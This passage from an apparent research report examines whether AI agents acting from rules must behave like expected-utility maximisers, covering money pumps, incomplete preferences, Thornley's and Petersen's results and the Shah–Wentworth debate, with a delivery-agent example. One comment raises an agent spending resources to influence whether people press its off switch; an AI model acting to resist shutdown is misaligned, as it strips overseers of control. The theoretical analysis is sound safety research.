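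This result also falls short of the coherence argument, which is about *expected* utility. Suppose an agent chooses between risky routes by checking first whether each has at least a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, and then whether it is certain to cost nothing. The toll road has a 95 per cent chance and costs £12, while the free road has an 85 per cent chance, so the agent takes the toll road. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the van makes the trip or a passing colleague delivers the parcel free and on time. The chance of arriving on time rises to 97.5 per cent for the toll road plan and 92.5 per cent for the free road plan. Both plans now pass the first test, but only the free road plan passes the second, so the agent switches to it. Mixing each option with the same third option has reversed the agent's preference, which violates the independence axiom. A utility function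 still ranks these plans, but the utility it gives a plan is not the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes.

### Strict priorities

A company's purchasing software might follow two rules: never lie to a supplier and, subject to that, save as much money as possible. When outcomes are uncertain, the software first minimises the chance of lying, and compares savings only to break ties. It prefers being honest and saving £100 to being honest and saving nothing, and it prefers either to lying, however much the lie would save.

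Continuity requires some lottery between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But the software ranks any lottery with a chance of a lie below being honest and saving nothing. A lottery with no chance of a lie guarantees the £100, which the software ranks above saving nothing. So no lottery is exactly as good as the middle outcome, and continuity fails.

The obvious repair is to give lying a very large negative utility. Let each pound saved count for 1 and a lie for −1,000,000. The software would then accept a chance p of lying in return for £100 whenever

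100(1 − p) − 1,000,000p > 0

which holds for any p below about 1 in 10,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. "Never lie" has become "lie only when the price is right".

Whether the difference matters depends on which choices the software will face. If chances of lying only ever differ in steps of one in a million, and no more than £1,000 is at stake, any penalty above £1 billion produces the same choices as the strict rule. An observer who saw only those choices couldn't tell the two apart. The software also has a utility function for choices without risk, because there are only two levels of honesty. We could score honesty as 1 and lying as 0, then add a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the money saved.

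Even this fails if the first priority comes in continuous degrees. Suppose an agent always prefers more safety and uses money only to break ties. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line, from the utility of that level with £0 to the utility of the same level with £1, and these stretches must not overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains. But there are only as many fractions as counting numbers, and there are more levels of safety than that, so no utility function can represent these preferences. Mandler and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, an agent with a usable checklist can't have strict priorities of this kind.

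### Comparisons, fallbacks and votes

A checklist asks about one option at a time. Many natural rules instead ask how options compare, and these can break transitivity even if the agent applies them in a fixed order. Suppose the delivery agent takes the cheaper of two routes if the difference is more than £5, and otherwise takes the faster. It has three routes:

| Route | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
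| A | £0 | 60 minutes |
| B | £4 | 50 minutes |
| C | £8 | 40 minutes |

B is faster than A and costs only £4 more, so the agent takes B over A. It takes C over B for the same reason. But C costs £8 more than A, so it takes A over C. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(B) > u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C), which cannot all be true.

A fallback rule can cause a different problem, in which adding an option that isn't chosen changes the choice between the others. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe someone who acts as morally as possible unless this would be too bad for them personally, in which case they ignore morality and do what suits them best. A courier firm might choose vehicles like this, using the greenest one available unless it costs more than £20 a trip, in which case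 it uses the cheapest. If it has a hybrid at £15 and a diesel at £8, it uses the hybrid. If it also has an electric van at £30, the greenest vehicle is too expensive, so the firm switches from the hybrid to the diesel.

A small change removes the problem. Suppose the firm uses the greenest vehicle if it meets an emissions standard, and otherwise the cheapest. All the firm's choices then fit one ranking, in which the vehicles that meet the standard come first, in order of greenness, and the rest follow in order of price. The two policies look similar, but only the second is equivalent to a utility function.

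Rules can also vote. Say that the delivery agent has one rule for speed, one for cost and one for noise, and that each ranks the routes A, B and C from best to worst:

- speed: A, B, C
- cost: B, C, A
- noise: C, A, B

Given two routes, the agent takes the one that most of its three rules rank higher. Speed and noise rank A above B, speed and cost rank B above C, and cost and noise rank C above A. Each rule is transitive on its own, but the agent's preferences form a cycle: it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for human voters in 1785. If all three routes are available at once, each rule ranks a different one first, and whichever the agent takes, two of the three rules rank another route higher.

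The agent's preferences form a circle because it counts the rules' votes. If each rule instead gave every route a fixed score and the agent added up the scores, the total would be a utility function. But somebody would have to decide how many points of speed are worth a point of quiet.

### When are two options the same?

The job sheet determines which of the delivery agent's two rules applies, so the rules never combine or conflict. If urgent and routine delays are different outcomes, as the firm's manager might say, we can easily write a utility function, which is the money the agent has left minus £20 for each hour of urgent delay and £4 for each hour of routine delay. If an hour of delay is the same outcome on both kinds of job, no utility function works, because the agent has two prices for that outcome.

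Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, recounts a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest can take one of two pieces of fruit and leave the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices look circular, but Sen replies that we have described them badly. Taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is rude, and the description should include that.

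Broome worried about where this would end. His character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is a mountain, though not if the alternative is Rome. Once we split "home" into two outcomes, his preferences form a tidy order:

home (instead of Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (instead of mountaineering)

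If we may always split outcomes like this, transitivity rules out nothing, because any circle of preferences disappears once we include what the agent turned down in the description of each outcome. Broome suggests two remedies. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people split outcomes as finely as they like but require them to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless there is a rational ground for preferring one. Both require a judgment about which preferences are rational, and the axioms don't supply one. Mamou concludes that standard decision theory assumes the description captures everything that matters to the agent, so we can't use it to judge whether a description is legitimate.

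James Dreier proposed a test that relies on the agent's own preferences. We ask Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home, without having turned down mountaineering, to going mountaineering. If he would, the difference between the two ways of staying at home matters to him. Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong answer. Someone could make the same three choices because a trip to Rome makes them homesick when they could have stayed at home. "Rome" would then be the outcome that needs splitting, and a question about staying at home wouldn't reveal that. The choice is also imaginary, since anyone who chooses home over mountaineering has turned mountaineering down.

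We can run this kind of test on the delivery agent by giving it one van and two parcels, one urgent and one routine, and making it decide which will arrive an hour late. If it pays £10 to move the delay to the routine parcel, it treats the two delays as different outcomes, and its two prices are consistent. If it doesn't care which parcel is late, its two prices are for the same thing, and it may also be spending more than it needs to on the time it saves. If it has no rule that covers the choice, its preferences may be incomplete.

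This test is weaker than Broome's remedies. An agent that used toll roads only for customers with angry voices might also pay to move delays from angry customers to calm ones. Those choices would fit a utility function, even though Broome could say that tone of voice is no reason to value an hour differently.

### How many rankings does it take?

We can also allow the agent several rankings, instead of splitting outcomes, and say that it uses different ones for different choices. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it offers steak, chicken and frogs' legs. No single ranking explains both choices, but two rankings can, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without. Switching between them is reasonable because a kitchen that serves frogs' legs can probably cook a steak well.

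But with enough rankings, we can explain any pattern of choices. If there are N options, N rankings with a different option at the top of each are enough, since whatever the agent picks is the best option according to one of them. In fact, N − 1 are always enough. Let b be an option that the agent does not choose when everything is available, and for each other option, write a ranking with that option first and b second. When the agent picks something other than b, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. When it picks b, at least one other option must be missing, and b is the best available option in the ranking that puts the missing option first.

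Kalai and colleagues proved that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of patterns of choice that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain falls to zero. If an agent chooses among a hundred options, we therefore learn a lot about it from an explanation with two rankings, but nothing from one with 99.

The number of rankings is still a poor measure of how complicated the agent is. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows a very simple rule, but explaining their choices takes 4 rankings for a list of 16 wines and 10 for a list of 1,024. Explaining a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale would take more than 9,400 rankings for 10,000 candidates. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* uses a more flexible model, in which the agent can combine several utility functions in a way that depends on the available options. Under one further assumption,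 the paper finds that at most five utility functions are generally enough for each "mistake" in the agent's choices.

Kalai and colleagues admit that counting rankings is crude, and that the diner's two rankings are convincing partly because it is easy to say when each applies. In this report's terms, the diner has a simple selector. So does the delivery agent, whose selector depends on one word on the job sheet. We should want selectors to be similarly simple when researchers fit mixtures of rankings to language models' choices.

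### If every history is its own outcome

If we split outcomes as finely as possible, every agent becomes coherent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2018. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy picks a after h, and 0 if it doesn't.

The agent earns a point at every step, and no other policy can earn more per step. This works for the delivery agent, for an agent whose rules produce cyclic preferences by voting, and for a robot that only twitches. If some other action would keep the robot running longer, the robot could give up a point now to collect more later, so the function must then give no points after the first departure from the policy.

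Shah concluded that coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates the argument as two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

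Agents that become more coherent may be unlikely to end up with utility functions like Shah's. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that if something makes the agent more coherent, it will more likely settle on valuing a red ball at twelve blue ones than start to want the exact sequence of trades it made. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about how agents change, not part of the theorems.

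John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected to the claim that all behaviour maximises utility. The coherence theorems he has in mind are about agents that spend resources, such as money or energy, and prefer not to waste them. Once we specify the resource and the outcomes it buys, many systems do not count as utility maximisers. For example, a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, so the theorems give a prediction about how it will swim, and that prediction could be false. Wentworth added that Shah's argument is weaker if we also know what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

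Counterfactual behaviour alone doesn't rule out Shah's function, because U(h, a) already covers every history the agent might meet. Ruling out a utility function requires that the same outcomes can appear in more than one choice. If the agent would take A over B, B over C and C over A, and the descriptions of A, B and C don't include what else was on offer, then no utility function fits. If the descriptions do include it, the outcomes differ from one choice to the next and a utility function can fit, as in Maurice's case. So Wentworth's reply works only if something other than the agent's behaviour fixes the descriptions.

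Shah conceded most of this. He agreed that the theorems have content once we know what counts as a resource, that this is often obvious for a particular system, and that expected utility maximisation is not an empty idea if we know the agent's counterfactual behaviour. He still held the narrower claim that we can't infer that a system is dangerous from its intelligence and coherence without a further assumption about what it cares about. He also thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but for reasons unrelated to the theorems.

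Preferences over whole histories also don't automatically fit the way many AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards step by step and learns to collect more of them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences over histories and uses a new axiom to establish when rewards can express them.

### What a fitted utility function predicts

A utility function is useful to an observer if it is shorter than the behaviour it describes. Twenty outcomes make 190 pairs, but twenty numbers are enough to predict which outcome the agent will choose from each pair. If the agent maximises expected utility, the same numbers also predict its choices between lotteries over those outcomes. Two prices predict what the delivery agent will do at any toll. Shah's function needs an entry for every action after every history, so it is no shorter than the policy, and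 only someone who already knows what the agent will do can use it.

Even a short and accurate utility function may not help much in predicting what an agent will do in a new context. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes assumptions that should make prediction easier. The agent maximises expected utility, observers can see the utility it receives, and its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the environment where they have watched it. But the observers don't know its world model, its picture of what causes what.

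Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The patients' health also depends on their blood pressure. The firm that runs the AI now wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set value. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything anyone has observed but disagree about these new patients. Their equations give the following chances of a good result:

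| | Original patients, either model | New patients, first model | New patients, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. We can't tell from an AI's past choices which model it has, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose, even though we know its utility function exactly.

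Past behaviour can sometimes rule out at least one decision in the new setting, and Bellot and colleagues derive a formula for when it does. This is more likely if the new conditions were already common in the old setting, and watching the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities further. But observers can't rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how. They also can't if the agent is maximising some proxy for the utility they can see and they know nothing about how the two are related.

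With the delivery agent, the uncertainty is about its rules. Suppose a job comes in marked "same-day". The fitted utility function has a price for an hour of urgent delay and a price for an hour of routine delay, but none for an hour of same-day delay. The agent will pay up to £4 to save an hour if its selector checks for the word "urgent" and treats everything else as routine, but up to £20 if it checks for "routine" and treats everything else as urgent. Both selectors would have made the same choices on every job so far.

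## Can an agent that acts from rules be money-pumped?

The delivery agent chooses its route by majority vote among its rules for speed, cost and noise. It prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no utility function fits its preferences. Suppose it has booked A and will pay £1 to switch to a route it prefers. A broker offers to switch its booking from A to C, then from C to B, then from B back to A, charging £1 each time. The agent accepts each offer because two of its three rules favour the switch. After three switches it has A again and £3 less, and the broker can repeat the cycle.

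The agent could avoid this by never paying for anything, but then it would be odd to say that it preferred C to A. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another will give up at least some small amount to get it.

### Looking ahead

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a better objection, that the standard pump only works on an agent that treats each choice as its last. An agent that knows the whole series of offers can use backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last offer and then reasoning back to the first.

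By the third offer, the voting agent would have spent £2 and hold B, and it would pay another £1 for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and £3 less. It would rather keep C, so it refuses the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C for £1, which it prefers to A, so it makes that one trade and stops.

But looking ahead doesn't protect it against every series of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, set out to exploit agents with circular preferences who do use backward induction. Gustafsson's book gives a pump of this kind, in which the broker makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the agent accepts one:

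1. Keep A and pay £1.
2. Swap A for B, free.
3. Swap A for C, free.

At the third offer the agent would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. The first is then a choice between getting B and paying £1 to keep A, and the agent pays the £1. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the series until the agent pays more than $1 million, as long as each small rise in the price leaves its preferences unchanged.

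A weakness of older money pumps against agents who look ahead is that they assume the agent expects to choose sensibly even after making a mistake. In this pump, the agent's first choice ends the series, so the argument doesn't need that assumption.

An agent that acts from rules may not look ahead at all. If its rules only have it compare the route it has with the route on offer, the crude pump is enough to exploit it.

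### When no rule covers the comparison

An agent's preferences are cyclic only if its rules conflict in a particular way. It may be more common for the agent to have no rule for some comparison. Suppose the delivery agent has booked a loading bay for the afternoon (A). Two alternatives are the same bay for £5 more (A−) and an extra driver for the afternoon (B). The agent prefers A to A−, but it has no rule for comparing bays with drivers, and a £5 difference in price doesn't change that. It therefore has a preferential gap between B and each version of the bay.

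The broker offers the driver in exchange for the bay. The agent has no objection, so it may agree. The broker then offers to swap back for £5, and the agent again has no objection. If it makes both trades, it has the bay it started with and £5 less. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

This money pump is weaker than the one against the voting agent, because this agent's preferences only permit the trades, whereas the voting agent's favoured every one. If the agent tossed a coin at each offer, it would keep the bay half the time, end up with the driver a quarter of the time, and lose £5 a quarter of the time. Gustafsson grants that this makes it a poor scheme for the exploiter, who may only have swapped a driver for a bay. Even so, the agent risks losing £5 and gets nothing in return.

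In 2023 Elliott Thornley proposed a rule that removes the risk by forbidding the agent to choose anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. An agent that has swapped the bay for the driver has turned down A. It ranks A− below A, so it refuses to buy the bay back at the higher price and keeps the driver. Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that he would swap two such goods in whichever direction helped him complete a pump, since an agent with no preference between them wouldn't object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule would refuse the trade that completes the pump.

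The rule would be a poor remedy if it made the agent turn down things it wanted. Thornley proves that it never does, on three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will meet, and it can reason by backward induction. The proof is short. Suppose the agent gives up X and goes on to a choice between Y and Z. The rule could force it to act against a preference only if it ruled out the option that the agent preferred, say Y. Then:

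- the agent prefers X to Y, because the rule rules out Y;
- it prefers Y to Z, because otherwise taking Z would not go against a preference;
- so it prefers X to Z, by transitivity.

So Y and Z are both worse than X. But an agent that could foresee this would not have given up X. The same reasoning works for longer series.

An agent that doesn't know what choices are coming, or can't reason backwards from them, may still be money-pumped. Thornley thinks we should then blame its ignorance or its reasoning, not its preferences. This is a fair defence of incomplete preferences, but it is less reassuring about agents that act from rules, because many of them have rules so that they needn't reason through a series of choices.

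Thornley concluded more broadly that no theorem proves the claim that the coherence argument depends on. The representation theorems aren't about losses, and the Dutch book theorem only constrains beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had named as the real argument, is about losses. It shows that a policy for choosing actions in the light of observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent must have such preferences to avoid losses.

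### The same rule in a circle

The added rule works much less well for the voting agent. That agent gives up A and pays £1 for C, and the broker then offers B for another £1. The agent would rather have B than C, because two of its three rules favour B. But it also prefers A to B and has already turned A down, so the added rule forbids the swap and the agent has to keep C. Thornley's proof fails here at the transitivity step, because this agent prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C.

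Suppose the broker next offers A back for free. The rule now forbids both accepting and refusing. If the agent accepts, it ends up with A and £1 less, which is worse than the A it started with and turned down. Refusing would mean keeping C when it has just turned down B, which it prefers to C.

The proof therefore covers repertoires that leave some comparisons open, but not those that produce cyclic preferences. This excludes majority voting and the delivery agent that takes the cheaper route if the costs differ by more than £5 and the faster route otherwise.

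### Is a refused option a sunk cost?

Gustafsson thinks that incomplete preferences are irrational. His argument relies on the assumption that how an agent should choose depends only on what it can still get. When the broker offers the bay back for £5, the agent has already lost its original booking, so that booking should not affect its choice. On this view, the second trade is fine considered alone, so the mistake must be the first trade, in which the agent gave up a free bay for something it did not prefer.

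The agent should therefore take precautions. It should avoid any choice that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. This stops the simple pump, since the agent will not give up the bay. But Gustafsson then builds a pump that exploits the precaution. Put in terms of the bay and the driver, the offers are:

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
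|---|---|---|
| First | It keeps the bay and pays £1 | It gets the second offer |
| Second | It keeps the bay and pays £2 | It gets the third offer |
| Third | It swaps the bay for the driver, free | It gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | It swaps the bay for the driver and pays £1 | It keeps the bay, free |

We can work backwards from the fourth offer, where the agent has no preference and so might accept or refuse. If it refuses the third offer, it might therefore pay £1 for a driver it could have had for nothing, and it can't get anything it prefers to a free driver. As a precaution, it would take the driver at the third offer. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between the bay for £2 and the driver, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer might then lead it to pay £2 for the bay, and can't lead to anything it prefers to keeping the bay for £1. So it pays the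 £1, although it could have kept the bay for nothing by refusing every offer.

An agent with Thornley's rule escapes this pump as well. Once it has refused to pay £1 for the bay, it will not pay £2. If it refuses the free driver, it will not pay £1 for the driver. It ends up with the bay or the driver without paying, and it never acts against a preference. It can do this because it remembers what it has refused and chooses accordingly, which Gustafsson's assumption about sunk costs rules out.

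Thornley's argument seems stronger than Gustafsson's for predicting what AI agents will do. Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires. He says that he isn't trying to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects, and that it doesn't matter how likely anyone is to meet a money pump. The coherence argument is a forecast about capable agents, and whatever keeps them from following dominated strategies could work just as well by making them remember options they have refused as by completing their preferences.

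Gustafsson weakens one objection to completeness, that no agent could hold an opinion about every pair of options. He compares a preference to a sum on a calculator, which hasn't stored the answer to every sum but has a procedure for finding it. A repertoire could be complete in the same way if it had a general procedure to use whenever no particular rule applied.

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, and for the form of independence that expected utility theory needs, assume that he has already established completeness. So does his argument for continuity, which he describes as only almost a money pump. Two results hold without completeness. Preferences must not run in a circle, and they must satisfy a weak form of independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option may remove a preference between them but must not reverse it. The checklist agent that switched from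 the toll road to the free road violates even this weak form.

### A proof for incomplete preferences

Thornley's argument covers agents that know which trades are coming. Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the idea to uncertainty and distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to do otherwise. The agent that tosses a coin over bays and drivers is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

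Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, works on whole plans. At each point, the agent sets aside any available plan that is worse than another. Among those left, it avoids any that was already worse than some plan available earlier. It may pick any plan that remains. Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule will be opportunistic, whether it picks its favourite plan at each step or reasons backwards from the end (backward induction). Only the proof for the first method requires that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He also shows that backward induction isn't enough on its own, so the part of the rule about earlier plans is needed.

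Instead of transitivity, the theorem assumes a weaker condition, which Petersen calls Suzumura consistency after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. If the agent ranks each option in a chain at least as high as the next, it must not strictly prefer the last option to the first. This condition allows gaps in the agent's preferences but rules out circles. The voting agent fails it, so Petersen's proof leaves out the same repertoires as Thornley's.

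Both rules also require the agent to keep a record. An agent that starts each job with only the job sheet can't follow either rule, because it can respond only to the present offer. Two copies of an agent that don't share their records have the same problem. The broker can get the bay from one copy in return for a driver, and sell the bay back to the other for the driver and £5. Each copy has made one permissible trade, and the firm that owns both has lost £5.

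### Committees that keep what they have

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) had already described agents whose incomplete preferences do them no harm. His example is a committee that chooses pizza toppings and changes them only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni, whatever else is on the pizza, and the other wants mushrooms. They will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but they won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, so a broker can't make any money out of them.

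Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. Each member has a utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member's utility falls. The number of members needed depends on the preferences, and the pizza example needs two.

Whether the broker can pump the delivery agent depends on how the agent combines its three rules. If two votes out of three are enough for a trade, the broker can pump it for ever. If all three rules had to agree, the broker would earn nothing, because no route beats another on speed, cost and noise together, and the agent would keep whichever of A, B and C it started with.

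Such an agent's preferences can depend on how it reached its current state. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can describe these preferences without contradiction by splitting "New York" into two states, one for each way of getting there. The traveller can't choose between these two states, because they can't change where they came from. Wentworth's real example is financial markets. They are very hard to exploit, yet in general no utility function describes a whole market, because what the traders buy overall at given prices depends on how wealth is spread among them, which depends on past trades.

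Thornley's rule gives an agent internal state of this kind. An agent holding a driver will refuse to buy the bay at £5 more if it gave up the bay earlier, but not if it has had the driver all along. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) calls the rule "history-driven" and points out that a utility function can also be about histories instead of the present state of the world. With such a function, the agent would again fit expected utility theory, though an observer could find the function as hard to use as Shah's.

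### Would the committee sign a contract?

Wentworth later rejected his own argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that agents like the pizza committee do follow dominated strategies, because the members could all gain from a contract that fills in the missing preferences.

Here is how that might go for a delivery agent with only two rules, one for speed and one for cost, each of which can veto a change. One of two offers will arrive tomorrow, with equal chances. The first saves 40 minutes and costs £2. The second saves £20 and takes 2 minutes longer. The cost rule vetoes the first and the speed rule vetoes the second, so the agent will refuse whichever arrives. Its possible plans compare as follows:

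| Plan | Average time saved | Average money saved |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 minutes | £0 |
| Accept both | 19 minutes | £9 |
| Accept only the first | 20 minutes | −£1 |
| Accept only the second | −1 minute | £10 |

Both rules rank accepting both offers above refusing both. Two people with these rankings would agree today to give up their vetoes. If the agent followed a similar agreement between its rules, then as the agreement covered more possible offers, it would have to set how much money a given amount of time is worth, and the agent would come to behave as if it had a single utility function.

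This is a real loss, and Thornley's rule doesn't prevent it if the agent applies it to one offer at a time. An agent that refuses tomorrow's offer has not chosen anything worse than an option it turned down earlier. The loss appears only when we compare plans made before anyone knows which offer will come.

Petersen replies that Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and leaves its current position only for something it prefers. An agent can have the same gaps in its preferences without favouring its current position in this way. It can compare the four plans today, rule out refusing both, choose any of the other three and stick to it. It then gets the gain without acting against any preference or filling the gaps, since it still has no preference among the three plans.

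In a more modest reply, Thornley accepts that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well get something close to an expected utility maximiser. But he denies that money pumps would push an agent that started with incomplete preferences into becoming one. He adds that an agent can have any number of gaps in its preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps may behave quite unlike a maximiser.

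In the comments on Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that an agent that picks a plan and keeps to it will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete. Someone who wants an agent that will never spend resources to settle a certain question, such as whether people press its off switch, cares about what the agent goes on to do, not which plans it once found acceptable.

Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat hay. But this doesn't mean that it prefers hay, and it might go to the water next time. Petersen also gives a formal result about an agent that keeps discovering options it had never thought of. New options can settle some of its open choices, because it may be bound by something it gave up earlier. But if the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare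 any two options in the same class but none in different classes, its choice will always stay open between at least as many options as there are classes.

Petersen has shown that an agent needn't lose anything by having incomplete preferences. Wentworth is also right that an observer who watches a single run may be unable to tell such an agent from a maximiser. But the observer would learn very little about what the agent seemed to be maximising. For example, an agent that accepts both of tomorrow's possible offers behaves as if a minute were worth between 5p and £10.

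### Keeping to a plan

The defence is different for Independence. In Yudkowsky's coin toss, heads gives the agent nothing and tails gives it whichever prize the switch is set to. This time, the switch starts at the 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and if the coin lands tails, the agent can then move it to the certain $1 million for free.

Before the toss, the agent has the gamble it wants, a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. But it can foresee that after tails it will prefer the certain $1 million and move the switch, so in effect it has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, which it likes less. It will therefore pay a penny to have the switch locked, though it could have had the same gamble for nothing by leaving the switch alone. This is Gustafsson's money pump for the weak form of independence, with Yudkowsky's numbers, and it works even on an agent that looks ahead.

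The money pump doesn't work on an agent that keeps to its plans. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this idea in 1990 and called it resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best at the start, in this case "leave the switch alone", and carries it out even if it would later choose differently. It pays nothing, even though its preferences still violate independence. The voting agent can also keep route A and its £1 if it resolutely follows a plan to refuse all three of the broker's offers.

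Agents that act from rules seem well suited to keeping to a plan. Vanberg's rule-followers wouldn't reconsider the plan after the coin lands tails, and "Never touch the switch once the coin has landed" is an easy rule to follow. But the agent needs the right rule before the coin lands, and a repertoire that developed in other conditions may not contain it.

Gustafsson lists six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In the simplest, the agent follows its plan while preferring not to, which he thinks is plainly irrational. The descriptions of the outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so if it still prefers the certain $1 million, it has no reason to leave the switch alone. The agent might reply that the plan serves its ends, because having the plan was better than not having it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason before the toss, but after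 tails the agent is comparing the plan with a certain $1 million and prefers the million.

In another version, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants to move the switch. Gustafsson objects that an agent that has to give up its preferences to avoid being exploited has conceded that something was wrong with them. He also says that changing one's preferences is a further option that should be among the agent's choices from the start, so the agent no longer faces the original problem.

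This is a disadvantage of resolute choice compared with Thornley's rule, which never requires an agent with transitive preferences to act against them. How much the objection matters for AI depends on what a preference is. If it is a judgment, an agent can act against it, and Gustafsson may be right that it shouldn't. But if it is only a fact about how the agent would choose, as Bales assumes, an agent that leaves the switch alone after tails has not acted against any preference. It chooses one prize when simply offered the two, and the other when a coin toss has come first. The agent keeps its penny even though no utility function over those prizes fits both choices, unless "$1 million after a coin toss" counts as a separate outcome.

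## Do rules that strike different trade-offs waste resources?

An agent wastes money if it follows one rule to buy something at a high price and another rule to turn down the same thing at a low price, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. This may be the strongest argument against acting from a repertoire, because it needs only the ordinary prices that an agent meets in its work. Money pumps, by contrast, need a trader who makes the right offers, and an agent can escape many of them by remembering what it has refused or by keeping to a plan.

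### One price for a life

Yudkowsky makes the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a hospital administrator called Robert, whom he borrows from a psychology experiment published in 2000. Robert can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old named Johnny, or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. Most people in the experiment were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky replies that the other needs include saving lives. He gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a list of options like these:

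| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train nurses in hygiene | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert wants to save as many lives as possible, counts every life equally and doesn't care about money for its own sake. If he buys the liver and turns down the dialysis machine, he could save two more people by buying the machine instead, and have $900,000 left to save others. He can make a similar swap whenever he pays more per life for one option than he would have paid for another he turned down. Once no such swaps remain, there is some price per life such that he has bought every option that costs less and none that costs more.

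So Robert acts as if lives had a price, though he may never think of one. Yudkowsky imagines him adjusting his choices until he can't see how to save anyone else. His choices may not determine an exact price. If he accepts every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, any price between those figures fits his choices equally well.

Yudkowsky allows for options that are large compared with the budget. Robert can't afford to save 100,000 people for $200 million, although that is only $2,000 each. Yudkowsky maintains that Robert will still buy the best options he can afford, but this isn't always true. Suppose his budget is $10 million, one option saves 14 people for $6 million, and two others save 10 people each for $5 million. The first is the best value, at about $429,000 a life, but after buying it Robert can't afford either of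 the others. He saves more people by buying the other two, at $500,000 a life. No maximum price per life would explain that choice, because any maximum that allowed those two would also allow the first. The argument therefore works best for agents that make many small purchases from a large budget, as a courier firm does when it pays tolls.

### Two prices for an hour

The delivery agent pays up to £20 to save an hour on urgent jobs and up to £4 on routine ones. Suppose that on one day it can save an hour on an urgent job for £18, and an hour on each of three routine jobs for £5 each. Following its rules, it pays the £18 and refuses the rest. If it had bought the three routine hours instead, it would have saved two more hours and spent £3 less.

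An agent with one limit for every job can't lose in this way. If it accepts any hour that costs less than £10 and refuses any that costs more, its choices maximise

10 × hours saved − pounds spent

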